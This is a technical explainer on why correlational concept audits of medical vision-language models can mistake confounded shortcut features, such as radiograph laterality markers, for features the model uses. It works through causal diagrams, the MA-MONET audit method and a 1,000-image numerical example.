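# Why correlational audits of vision-language models flag shortcut features the model does not use

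## The hospital marker example and the terms needed to follow it

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and a written prompt and answers in words. Given a chest X-ray and asked whether the patient has pneumonia, it will produce an answer, but the answer does not show a doctor which parts of the image led to it. One way to investigate this is a correlational audit, in which auditors run a collection of images through the model, score each image for many visual features, and report the features whose scores rise and fall with the model's answers. The audit needs only the model's outputs, so it works even on commercial systems that outsiders can query but not inspect internally. However, it can also report features that have no influence on the model.

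Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain how this could happen with a thought experiment in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. Two features of a chest radiograph might predict pneumonia. One is opacity in the lung fields, the pale patches that radiologists look for. The other is the laterality marker, the small "L" or "R" token that a technician places at the edge of the image to show which side of the body is which. The marker's style often differs between hospitals. It has nothing to do with the lungs, but if sicker patients tend to get one style, the marker still predicts disease.

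A well-trained model's answers might depend on the opacities and not on the marker. An auditor who has not seen the model's training data collects radiographs from their own hospital, where the marker and pneumonia are very strongly correlated. The model answers "pneumonia" when an image shows opacities. In this hospital, those are mostly the images with the marker, so the marker's score rises and falls with the model's answers, and the auditor lists the marker as an important feature. Yet erasing the marker from every image, or pasting it into every image, would not change any of the model's answers.

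The hospital marker example is a thought experiment, so its conclusion depends on its premises. Janizek and colleagues introduce the model with the words "One can imagine", and they use it to argue against MA-MONET, a correlational audit that Kim and colleagues published in 2024, without applying MA-MONET to any radiographs. Janizek and colleagues' paper does include a small experiment on real chest radiographs, but they asked a model to tell normal images from abnormal ones and did not compare markers with pneumonia. Their measured evidence against correlational audits comes from computer-drawn shapes.

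### The terms

Two different models take part in such an audit. The *target model* is the vision-language model under audit. Auditors usually turn its answer into a number, such as the probability it assigns to the word "pneumonia"; call that number $f(x)$ for an image $x$, with the prompt held fixed. The *labelling model* is a separate image-text model, such as CLIP, which scores how strongly a named concept appears in an image. That number is the *concept score*. The labelling model stands in for a human who would otherwise have to tag every image by hand, and it plays no part in producing the target model's answers. (Usage varies. Janizek and colleagues call the target model a "large multimodal model" and keep "vision-language model" for the labelling model.)

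The *probe set* is the collection of images on which the auditor runs the target model. The term comes from older work on image classifiers. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that the probe set is typically not the model's training data, and that researchers have mostly chosen it because its images were already labelled with concepts.

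A *shortcut feature* predicts the label in some data without being evidence of the condition itself. The marker is a shortcut feature, and so is a chest drain in a radiograph of a collapsed lung, since doctors insert the drain after making the diagnosis. *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on editing chest X-rays, describes shortcut learning as a model's use of spurious correlations in its training data to reach decisions. A marker can be a shortcut feature in a hospital's archive even if no model has learned to use it, and the thought experiment depends on that possibility.

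Next comes the distinction between association and effect. Let $m = 1$ when an image has the marker and $m = 0$ when it does not. The *association* between the marker and the model's output, in a given probe set, is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid m=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid m=0],$$

the average output on the images that happen to have the marker, minus the average output on those that don't. Audits often report a correlation coefficient instead, but for a marker that is simply present or absent, one is zero exactly when the other is. The two averages run over different patients. If the patients with the marker are sicker, the averages will differ for any model that is any good at detecting sickness.

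The *interventional effect* compares each image with itself. Take one radiograph, produce a version with the marker and a version without it, keep everything else the same, and subtract one output from the other. Averaged over images, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(m=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid do(m=0)],$$

where "do" means that someone set the marker rather than found it there. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave this definition for image classifiers. It assumes that one can change a single concept and leave the others alone, which they acknowledge may fail, for instance when two concepts exclude each other. For a token in the corner of a radiograph the assumption is fairly safe, because an editor can paint over a few square centimetres of dark background. It is much less safe for something like "the patient looks frail".

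A model *uses* a feature if the feature has a nonzero interventional effect on the model's output, on average or in some images. The definition includes effects in some images because a marker could raise the pneumonia probability in images of men and lower it in images of women, for an average effect of zero. Applied strictly, the definition would include far too much, since almost any change of pixels changes a neural network's output slightly. In practice, the question is whether the effect is large enough to matter. A *false alarm* is an audit's report that a model uses a feature it does not use.

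In the thought experiment, the association between the hospital marker and the model's output is real and large, but the marker's interventional effect on the output is zero. An auditor who uses the association to measure the effect therefore raises a false alarm.

### Why the probe set can mislead

Auditors often can't check whether a model's training data link markers to pneumonia. If they could and found no link, the model would be unlikely to have learned one, and they could discount the marker. Janizek and colleagues note that many models, such as Meta's LLaMA, come with open weights (anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained network) but without the training data.

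Large developers of general-purpose models have been disclosing less about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their flagship models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which the companies revealed least. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, even though they all release their models' weights. The index does not cover specialist medical models, but a hospital that adapts one of these general models also lacks any information its developer did not disclose.

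Without the training data, the auditor cannot check whether the probe set resembles it. The probe set may contain correlations that the model never learned, or lack ones that it did. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with the same methods on two different probe sets. "Dog" was among the most important concepts for recognising a cornfield with the first set, but not with the second. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the images in the first set and 0.5% of those in the second, and the team suspects that this kind of difference is responsible. They advise auditors to choose probe images that resemble the training data, which requires access to that data.

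An auditor who could see the training data would learn which shortcuts were available to the model, but would still have to examine the model to find out whether it used one. Goyal and colleagues imagine a bicycle classifier trained on images in which cars and bicycles appear together with a correlation of 0.8. The images are varied enough, and the classifier powerful enough, that it learns to recognise bicycles without relying on cars, so removing the cars from the pictures barely changes its output.

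### Markers and hospitals in real radiographs

This matters because markers and disease can be related in practice, and image models can use that relationship. The classic evidence comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which studied an older kind of model, convolutional neural networks. These image classifiers output probabilities for a fixed set of labels and take no written prompt. The study used 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University network.

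Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The gap was partly due to differences in patients, since most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use on inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labeling rules also contributed. The software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist explicitly raised it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two collections followed.

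With a gap that size, the hospital alone is a strong predictor of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They then tried a rule that ignored the radiographs and ranked every image by the pneumonia rate of its hospital. This rule reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test images, because Mount Sinai supplied only 27% of the images in the two collections but 91% of the pneumonia cases.

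A network trained on both hospitals together did better still, scoring 0.931 on the pooled test set. But the same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Networks trained on just one hospital scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH on their own patients. Pooling the data therefore made the network little or no better at telling sick from healthy within either hospital. The pooled score was high largely because the network ranked one hospital's patients above the other's.

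For that, a network has to be able to tell the hospitals apart, which turned out to be easy. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones, and 95.59% of the much smaller Indiana set.

The three collections differ in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They drew five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how many of the cases came from each hospital. They tested each network on new images from the same two hospitals (internal) and on images from Indiana (external).

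| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on internal and external test images. As the hospital became more predictive, the internal score rose and the external score, if anything, fell. The apparent external decline, from 0.732 to 0.641, is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals are wide. The gap between internal and external scores is well supported, since it was statistically significant in all four imbalanced cohorts and absent in the balanced one. This is good evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital when it helped them predict the disease. The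 network trained on the balanced cohort is also the closest in the study to the well-trained model of the thought experiment, because its images still contained signs of the hospital but those signs did not predict pneumonia.

The study by Zech and colleagues is famous for heatmaps that highlight the laterality marker. These heatmaps came from the network that identified the hospital, not from the networks that detected pneumonia. Zech and colleagues divided each radiograph into a grid of 49 regions and computed how strongly each region pointed to NIH. The corners contributed especially strongly, and on individual images the hot spot was often the marker, a metal token. Janizek and colleagues cite this work in their introduction for the claim that models tend to look at hospital-specific factors such as laterality markers. The claim is correct for the hospital classifier. For a pneumonia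 model, the heatmaps establish that the marker is available as a cue, but they don't show whether the model used it.

The network could have recognised the hospital without using the token, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% confidence. Testing whether the marker itself mattered requires changing it and observing the output, as DeGrave and colleagues later did by swapping markers between images.

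Later studies of public radiograph collections are consistent with this. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network that identified almost perfectly which of four collections an image came from. They list embedded text markers among the likely causes, along with scanner hardware and image processing, but did not test the causes separately. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, came closer to doing so by cropping the images to the lungs and covering the top two corners, where most such artefacts sit, with black patches. Their best network still identified the right collection 99.28% of the time, and 98.96% of the time when they blanked out everything except heart and lung tissue. The marker is therefore at most a small, dispensable part of what identifies a hospital's images.

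The thought experiment also requires the marker and disease to be correlated *within* the auditor's own hospital, so the marker must vary among that hospital's images. Such variation existed at Mount Sinai, where Zech and colleagues found that the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency images carried distinctive text indicating left or right. Pneumonia labels appeared on 41.1% of the portable images from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The team noticed the difference in text only when they inspected images manually.

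Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They studied PadChest, a collection from a single Spanish hospital with scanners from two manufacturers, Imaging Dynamics and Philips. The Imaging Dynamics images have an "R" marker in the corner. They report that 39 of the 54,344 Imaging Dynamics images show a collapsed lung, compared with 344 of the 53,742 Philips images, a ninefold difference in rate. The rates for an enlarged heart are almost equal, at 8.7% and 9.2%. An auditor using these images as a probe set could expect a decent detector of collapsed lungs to show an association with the scanner and its marker, and a decent detector of enlarged hearts to show almost none, even if neither model used the marker.

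Pedersen and colleagues asked instead whether the image encoder of a medical model called MedCLIP shows signs of relying on such cues. For collapsed lungs in PadChest, they found a pattern that resembled a shortcut, but they could not tell whether it came from the "R" or from the scanner's characteristic noise, because the two always appeared together.

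## How association-based audits score visual features

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a laterality marker can sort radiographs by hand into those with the marker and those without. This is slow even for one feature, and it cannot find a shortcut that nobody suspected. Association-based audits avoid both problems by using a labelling model to score every image for hundreds or thousands of named concepts.

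### From an image to a concept score

A labelling model such as CLIP has two neural networks, one that turns an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and another that turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. The developers train both networks on captioned images, adjusting them until the embedding of each image is close to its own caption's and far from other captions'. Anyone can then compare any image with any phrase, including phrases that never appeared as captions.

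The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. If $v_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $t_k$ is the embedding of concept $k$, the concept score is

$$Y_{i,k} = \frac{v_i \cdot t_k}{\|v_i\|\,\|t_k\|}.$$

The cosine similarity between an image embedding and a word embedding equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Janizek and colleagues use this number without adjusting it, with an open version of CLIP and a list of 20,000 common English words plus some medical terms. Scoring 400 images for 20,000 words takes 20,400 embeddings and 8 million dot products, which is little work for a modern computer.

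The raw cosine depends partly on how the auditor words the prompt. "This is a skin image of ulcer" will match a photograph of skin to some extent whether or not it shows an ulcer. MONET, the labelling model behind MA-MONET, corrects for this. Its developers, a team from the University of Washington and Stanford, started from CLIP and trained it further on 105,550 dermatology images with accompanying text from journal articles and textbooks. To score an image, MONET compares it with the concept prompt and also with a reference prompt that leaves the concept out ("This is a skin image of"). If the two cosines are $s_{i,k}$ and $s_{i,0}$, the normalised score is

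$$p_{i,k} = \frac{e^{s_{i,k}/\lambda}}{e^{s_{i,k}/\lambda} + e^{s_{i,0}/\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that the model learned in training. The score is 0.5 when the image is equally close to both prompts. Small differences in cosine matter a lot: if $\lambda$ were 0.01, cosines of 0.27 and 0.25 would give a score of 0.88. The team also averages over synonyms for the concept and over several wordings of the prompt.

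In results posted in 2023, before journal publication, suinleelab, the laboratory that built MONET, tested the accuracy of its scores on 21 concepts that dermatologists had labelled by hand. MONET's mean AUC was 0.766, against 0.692 both for ordinary CLIP and for a network trained directly on the hand labels. The laboratory therefore reported that MONET outperformed such networks, but on the code page for the 2024 journal article it claims only that MONET performs "competitively" with them. A mean AUC of 0.766 still means that a good deal of labelling error enters the audit at this first step.

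MONET can also find features unrelated to disease, such as purple pen marks, stickers, hair and fingernails, which an auditor looking for shortcuts needs. Newer labelling models cover more than dermatology. SmartX Lab's *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision–Language Pre-training* (2026) introduces one of these, a general biomedical model called ConceptCLIP.

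### Comparing two groups of images

With a way to score images, the simplest analysis is to compare two groups of them. The MONET team calls its version concept differential analysis. It scales every embedding to length one, averages the image embeddings in each group to get $m_+$ and $m_-$, and projects the difference onto the concept's text embedding:

$$D_k = t_k \cdot (m_+ - m_-) = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i \in +} Y_{i,k} \; - \; \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i \in -} Y_{i,k}.$$

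The second equality holds because the dot product with an average is the average of the dot products. So $D_k$ is the mean cosine score in the first group minus the mean cosine score in the second.

The team applied this method to the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public collection of magnified photographs of skin lesions, with 10,091 malignant and 61,151 benign images. Ulcers and erosions were most strongly associated with the malignant images, and orange stickers with the benign ones. Chanwoo Kim, the lead author, explained in the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* that doctors often used the stickers on children, whose lesions tend to be benign.

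This comparison did not use a target model, so the finding is about the archive. A classifier trained on those images may or may not learn to treat an orange sticker as a sign of a harmless lesion. To audit a model, the auditor has to group the images by the model's behaviour.

### MA-MONET

MA-MONET ("model auditing with MONET") forms the groups from the model's mistakes. The auditor needs test images with known diagnoses, along with the target model's prediction for each, and then proceeds as follows:

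1. Cluster the test images by appearance. The MONET team took embeddings from a general-purpose image classifier, reduced them to 50 dimensions and applied k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
2. Compute the target model's accuracy on the whole test set and within each cluster. Every cluster below the overall accuracy counts as low-performing.
3. Pair each low-performing cluster with its nearest neighbour (by distance between cluster centres) among the clusters that beat the overall accuracy.
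4. Run concept differential analysis on the pair to find concepts that are more present in the low-performing cluster.
5. Drop any concept whose normalised score in the low-performing cluster is below 0.5, and rank the rest.

The pairing is meant to remove obvious differences between clusters. Suppose two clusters both show dark moles and the model does badly on only one. A concept that separates those two clusters is a better clue to the errors than one that separates moles from rashes.

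To test the procedure, the team planted shortcuts in training data. They trained convolutional networks to recognise malignant lesions from 500 malignant images that all showed a certain concept, such as crust, and 500 benign images that did not. In the test set, the benign images had the concept and the malignant ones lacked it. The team used five concepts with 20 random draws each, for a total of 100 settings. The networks' mean AUC was 0.779 on validation images and 0.458 on the reversed test images. Because 0.458 is worse than guessing, the networks must have relied on the planted concept or on something correlated with it.

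The team then counted how often the planted concept appeared near the top of MA-MONET's lists and repeated the count with labels from ordinary CLIP.

| Planted concept recovered in | With MONET | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 59% | 27% |
| Top 2 | 80% | 52% |
| Top 3 | 89% | 66% |

Both columns use the same clusters, so the large difference between them comes from the labelling model. The absolute rates are harder to interpret because the rules for a hit were lenient. In each setting about 20 of the 40 clusters were low-performing, and a hit in any of them counted. The team also accepted two concepts as correct in the average setting, because planting one concept often planted another (when papules went with malignant images, for instance, plaques went with benign ones). If two of 48 concepts are correct, 20 independent random picks would include a correct one 57% of the time. Lists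 from similar clusters tend to repeat each other, so random guessing would probably succeed less often in practice. Even after a hit, an auditor would still have to work out which entry in the 20 lists was correct.

For anyone concerned about false alarms, a bigger limitation is that the benchmark includes no networks that had learned to ignore a potential shortcut. Every network had a planted shortcut to learn, so the benchmark measures how often MA-MONET finds shortcuts that models have learned, but not how often it flags features they ignore.

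### Redness in Vienna and Barcelona

The team also tried MA-MONET on a problem without a planted answer, a model trained at one hospital and tested at another. They used the two largest cohorts in the ISIC archive, 9,873 images from the Medical University of Vienna and 12,302 from the Hospital Clínic de Barcelona. Concept differential analysis comparing malignant with benign images showed that red lesions tended to be benign in Vienna and malignant in Barcelona. Redness differed more between the two hospitals than any other concept on the list.

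A network trained in Vienna had an AUC of 0.885 on Vienna's images and 0.707 on Barcelona's. Several of the Barcelona clusters on which it did badly were assigned concepts related to redness. In one, whose concepts included "erythema" (reddened skin) and "salmon", the network classified 55 of 74 malignant lesions as benign. A network trained in Barcelona had an AUC of 0.844 on Barcelona's images and 0.741 on Vienna's. In its worst cluster, whose concepts included "pinkish", "erythema" and "red", it classified 103 of 197 benign lesions as malignant. One would expect these errors if each network had learned how redness related to malignancy at its own hospital.

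That makes redness a strong candidate for the cause, but nobody changed the colour of an image to see whether the prediction changed, and images from the two hospitals may differ in other ways that accompany redness. In the Vienna network's worst cluster, the top concepts were blue, black and grey instead.

The MONET team mostly treats concepts found this way as hypotheses about the cause of the errors, though it sometimes says more strongly that MA-MONET detects the concepts that lead to errors. Both descriptions concern errors, whereas in the hospital marker example the audit flags the marker because it correlates with the model's pneumonia predictions, right or wrong. MA-MONET as published would list the marker only if it were more common in a cluster where the model does badly than in the similar cluster where it does well. This could happen even if the model ignores the marker, for example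 if the machines whose images carry it also produce blurrier pictures, but that would be a different mistake from the one Janizek and colleagues describe.

### Correlating concept scores with the output

For their own experiments, Janizek and colleagues used a simpler stand-in for MA-MONET that does look at predictions. For each concept, it takes the concept scores across the probe set and the target model's output probabilities on the same images, and computes the Pearson correlation between them:

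$$r_k = \frac{\sum_i (Y_{i,k} - \bar{Y}_k)(f(x_i) - \bar{f})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (Y_{i,k} - \bar{Y}_k)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar{f})^2}}.$$

Here $\bar{Y}_k$ and $\bar{f}$ are averages over the probe set. The result lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means that the model tends to assign a higher probability of, say, pneumonia to images with more of the concept. Sorting the concepts by $r_k$ produces the audit's list. The method doesn't involve clustering. It also doesn't require the true diagnoses, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the model was right.

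If the target model gives only yes or no, the correlation becomes another comparison of two groups. Let $q$ be the share of images that get a yes, $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of the concept's scores, and $D_k$ the difference in mean score between the yes images and the no images. Then

$$r_k = \frac{D_k \sqrt{q(1-q)}}{\sigma_k}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ is the same for every concept, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Dividing by $\sigma_k$ does affect it, by stopping a concept from ranking high merely because its scores are widely spread. Otherwise, the method is concept differential analysis with groups formed from the model's answers, whereas MA-MONET forms them from the model's accuracy.

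In those experiments, the Pearson score got the direction of a planted feature's effect right only 18% of the time, compared with 92% for a gradient-based method. The experiments did not use the MA-MONET procedure itself, with its clusters and error rates.

### Other searches by association

MA-MONET's way of describing a group of images in words resembles that of an earlier method, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022), which associates concepts with kinds of error. Domino looks for groups of images that have similar embeddings, the same true label and the same prediction, so that each group tends to contain one kind of error, such as collapsed lungs that a model misses because the patient has no chest drain. To name a group, Domino averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average for its most common class, and returns the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the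 result.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they knew the problem group, and it found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It did less well when a model failed on everyday photographs because it had learned a correlated feature, the kind of error most relevant here. Sorting those images by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's grouping. After finding the groups, the team did not intervene on the images, but suggests improving the training data or the training method as the next step.

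Domino chooses its descriptions from a prepared list of phrases. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023, a different group from MONET's) introduced Bias-to-Text, which gets its vocabulary from the images instead. A captioning model describes a class's misclassified images, and software extracts common keywords from the captions. CLIP then scores each keyword by its average similarity to the misclassified images minus its average similarity to the correctly classified ones, which is again $D_k$. On ImageNet, this produced the keyword "flower" for ants that the classifier had mistaken for bees.

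The team then trained a new classifier, using the keywords to identify the groups that needed protection. For a classifier of blond hair in celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 47.7% to 90.4%. This improvement is useful and gives some evidence that the keywords identified something real. However, it came from changing the model, and the team did not add flowers to pictures of ants or remove them. They also warn that captioning models may describe medical images poorly.

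*RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) searches for smaller features in CLIP-type models used as classifiers. It cuts images into regions and clusters the regions that look alike. For each class, it then compares the model's accuracy on images with and without each kind of region. A second score checks whether regions of that kind are the ones that best match the model's wrong answers. This check uses the target model's embeddings, so RaVL needs more access to the model than the other methods do.

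On chest radiographs, PubMedCLIP was 15.3 percentage points more accurate at recognising enlarged hearts when metal clips from the patient's clothing were visible. In RaVL, Varma and colleagues call this a spurious correlation that the model has learned. They may well be right, but patients with visible clips could also have had more obviously enlarged hearts. Erasing the clips from the images would help show which explanation is correct. RaVL instead retrains the model to give less weight to the suspect regions.

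*Seeing What's Not There* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) presents SpurLens, the only one of these four methods built for models that take a prompt and answer in words. GPT-4 proposes objects that commonly appear alongside a target object, such as a road near a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks a set of photographs, either all with the target object or all without it, by how confidently it detects each proposed object. The auditor asks the model being tested whether it sees the target object and compares the rate of "yes" answers on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs.

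On COCO, a standard photograph collection, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in 87.6% of photographs that had the strongest cue for the object and 69.7% of those that lacked it. When the object was absent, the model wrongly reported it in 9.8% of photographs with the cue and 1.1% of those without. Picking the cue with the largest gap from a long list exaggerates the gap somewhat, but SpurLens did find larger gaps than random rankings selected the same way.

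These gaps also come from comparing different photographs, which may differ in more than the cue. A fire hydrant in a warehouse may be hard to spot because the light is bad rather than because the street is missing. In a further experiment, Hosseini and colleagues intervened on the images by deleting the patches that showed the target object before the model processed them. The models often still reported the object, and did so more often when the cue was present. But the experiment left the cue unchanged, and measuring the cue's interventional effect would have required deleting it.

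Unlike the Pearson score, Bias-to-Text, RaVL and SpurLens compare images with the same true label, so the auditor needs to know the true labels. In the hospital marker example, they would compare pneumonia patients who have the marker with pneumonia patients who don't. This would remove much of the association between the marker and the model's output, but not necessarily all of it, since pneumonia is easier to see in some patients than in others.

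### Why auditors choose these methods

The Pearson score requires only some images, a list of words, a labelling model that anyone can download, and the target model's outputs. MA-MONET also requires diagnoses, but neither method requires concepts labelled by hand, which saves specialists a great deal of time in medicine. Dermatologists labelled 3,886 images for SkinCon, the main hand-labelled collection of skin concepts, while the ISIC archive has more than 70,000.

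The results are also easier to read than heatmaps. A heatmap can highlight a token in the corner of a radiograph, but it can't single out a reddish tint that covers a whole photograph. With a concept audit, auditors can name the tint in words that doctors already use. Because scoring another concept takes almost no extra work, they can also include thousands of concepts that they have no particular reason to suspect.

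The hardest advantage of association audits to replace is that they don't need access to a model's internals. Gradient-based methods need the model's internal activations, which companies that sell access through an API (an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs) generally don't provide. Janizek and colleagues acknowledge that their own method therefore cannot audit such models. To explain odd behaviour that another study had found in ChatGPT-4o, they had to find an open model that behaved similarly and examine that instead. An association audit could have tested ChatGPT-4o directly. Even if an API returns words without probabilities, the auditor can ask the question in several ways and count the answers, as Hosseini and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini.

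## Why a marker the model ignores gets a high score

In the hospital marker example, the marker gets a high score because pneumonia influences both the marker and the model's answers. Epidemiologists call a shared cause like this a confounder, and they have methods for calculating how large the resulting correlation will be.

### The causal diagram

The arrows in a causal diagram run from causes to effects. In the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), an arrow means that one variable directly affects another in at least one individual, and a missing arrow means that there is no direct effect in any individual. In an audit, the individuals are images, so an arrow from a feature to the model's answer means that the model uses the feature in at least one image.

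For the hospital marker, the diagram fits on one line:

$$\text{marker} \leftarrow \text{ward} \leftarrow \text{pneumonia} \rightarrow \text{opacity} \rightarrow \text{answer}$$

In the diagram, pneumonia affects the answer through the opacities, on the right, and the marker through the patient's ward, on the left. For example, the sickest patients may stay on wards where staff use portable machines, which put their own style of marker on images. No arrow leaves the marker, so changing it would change nothing else in the diagram. The marker and the answer are still correlated because both depend on pneumonia.

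Goyal and colleagues draw a more general diagram for image classifiers, in which every concept in a picture affects the image and the image affects the classifier's output. A marker can influence the answer only through the pixels, and whether it does depends on the trained network. The link between the marker and pneumonia depends on the hospital. The correlation between the marker and the answer reflects both, but the auditor wants to know only whether the marker influences the network's answer.

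A network can ignore a feature that predicted the label well in its training data. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal from vertical bars, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. With enough training data, the network gave the same answer when they changed a bar's colour. Bars are much simpler than radiographs, so this result shows only that such a model is possible.

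### The product formula

Let $d = 1$ if the patient has pneumonia and $d = 0$ if not. As before, $m$ records whether the image has the marker, and $f$ is the model's output. Suppose that $m$ and $f$ are independent among patients with pneumonia, and also among patients without it. The diagram implies this, because the only path from the marker to the answer runs through pneumonia. Then

$$\text{corr}(m, f) = \text{corr}(m, d) \times \text{corr}(d, f).$$

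To derive the formula, split the covariance of $m$ and $f$ into a part within the two patient groups and a part between them:

$$\text{cov}(m,f) = \mathbb{E}[\text{cov}(m,f \mid d)] + \text{cov}(\mathbb{E}[m \mid d],\, \mathbb{E}[f \mid d]).$$

The within-group part is zero by assumption. For the other part, let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the shares of sick and well patients whose images have the marker, and let $b_1$ and $b_0$ be the model's average outputs for the sick and the well. Since $d$ takes only two values, each average is a straight line in $d$. For example, $\mathbb{E}[m \mid d] = a_0 + (a_1 - a_0)d$. Therefore

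$$\text{cov}(m,f) = (a_1 - a_0)(b_1 - b_0)\,\text{var}(d).$$

By the same reasoning, $\text{cov}(m,d) = (a_1 - a_0)\,\text{var}(d)$ and $\text{cov}(d,f) = (b_1 - b_0)\,\text{var}(d)$. Substituting these in gives

$$\text{cov}(m,f) = \frac{\text{cov}(m,d)\,\text{cov}(d,f)}{\text{var}(d)},$$

and dividing both sides by the standard deviations of $m$ and $f$ gives the product formula.

*Linearity Properties of Bayes Nets with Binary Variables* (Danks and Glymour, 2013) states this result as a lemma for the case where all variables are binary. The proof of a similar lemma in *Robust Estimation of Tree Structured Ising Models* (2020) also uses the fact that a line fits any two points. But only $d$ has to be binary, so the formula also holds when $f$ is a probability or when a continuous concept score replaces $m$.

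The independence assumption can fail in a real hospital. If pneumonia patients on the portable-machine wards have more extensive opacities than other pneumonia patients, the model will detect their disease more often. The marker will then be correlated with the model's answer even among pneumonia patients, so the within-group part of the covariance will be positive. This makes the overall correlation larger than the product formula predicts, even though the model still ignores the marker.

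### A worked example with 1,000 radiographs

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 radiographs, half of them from patients with pneumonia. The marker appears on 90% of the sick patients' images and 10% of the well patients'. The model uses only opacity, and it is right 90% of the time in each group, whether or not the marker is there.

| Patients | Images | Model answers "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, marker | 450 | 405 |
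| Pneumonia, no marker | 50 | 45 |
| No pneumonia, marker | 50 | 5 |
| No pneumonia, no marker | 450 | 45 |

The model answers "pneumonia" on 410 of the 500 images with the marker (82%) and on 90 of the 500 without it (18%). Because half the images have the marker and half get the answer "pneumonia", the correlation between the marker and the answer equals the difference between these rates, 0.64. The product formula gives the same number, since the marker's correlation with disease and the disease's correlation with the answer are both 0.8.

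If the marker were erased from every image, or pasted into all 1,000, the model would still answer "pneumonia" on the same 500, so the marker's interventional effect is zero.

To interpret the difference of 64 percentage points as the marker's effect, the auditor would have to assume that the unmarked images would also get the answer "pneumonia" 82% of the time if they had the marker. *Causal Inference* calls this kind of assumption exchangeability. It fails here because 90% of the marked images show sick patients and only 10% of the unmarked ones do.

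A model that ignores the lungs could produce the same correlation. If it relies on the marker and some irrelevant detail, such as background brightness, and answers "pneumonia" on 82% of marked images and 18% of unmarked ones, its correlation with the marker is also 0.64, but this time the interventional effect is 0.64 too. An auditor who sees only markers and answers cannot tell the two models apart by any statistical method. True diagnoses would help distinguish them, since the second model is right only about 76% of the time, but the Pearson score doesn't use them.

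The auditor's result also depends on the hospital. Here is the first model, the one that reads only opacity, at three hospitals that differ only in where the marker appears:

| Marker on sick / well patients' images | "Pneumonia" answers with / without marker | Correlation | Interventional effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 82% / 18% | 0.64 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% / 90% | 18% / 82% | −0.64 | 0 |

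Auditors at three hospitals could disagree about the same marker. One could report that it raises the model's pneumonia predictions, another that it has no effect on them, and the third that it lowers them. The second would be right, but only because that hospital happens to use the marker equally often on sick and well patients.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they combine data from several places. In *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, Yoo and Ioannidis (2026) simulated ten sites with 500 people each. The exposure had the same true effect at every site, but an unmeasured confounder varied in strength and direction between sites. The estimated effects differed substantially from site to site.

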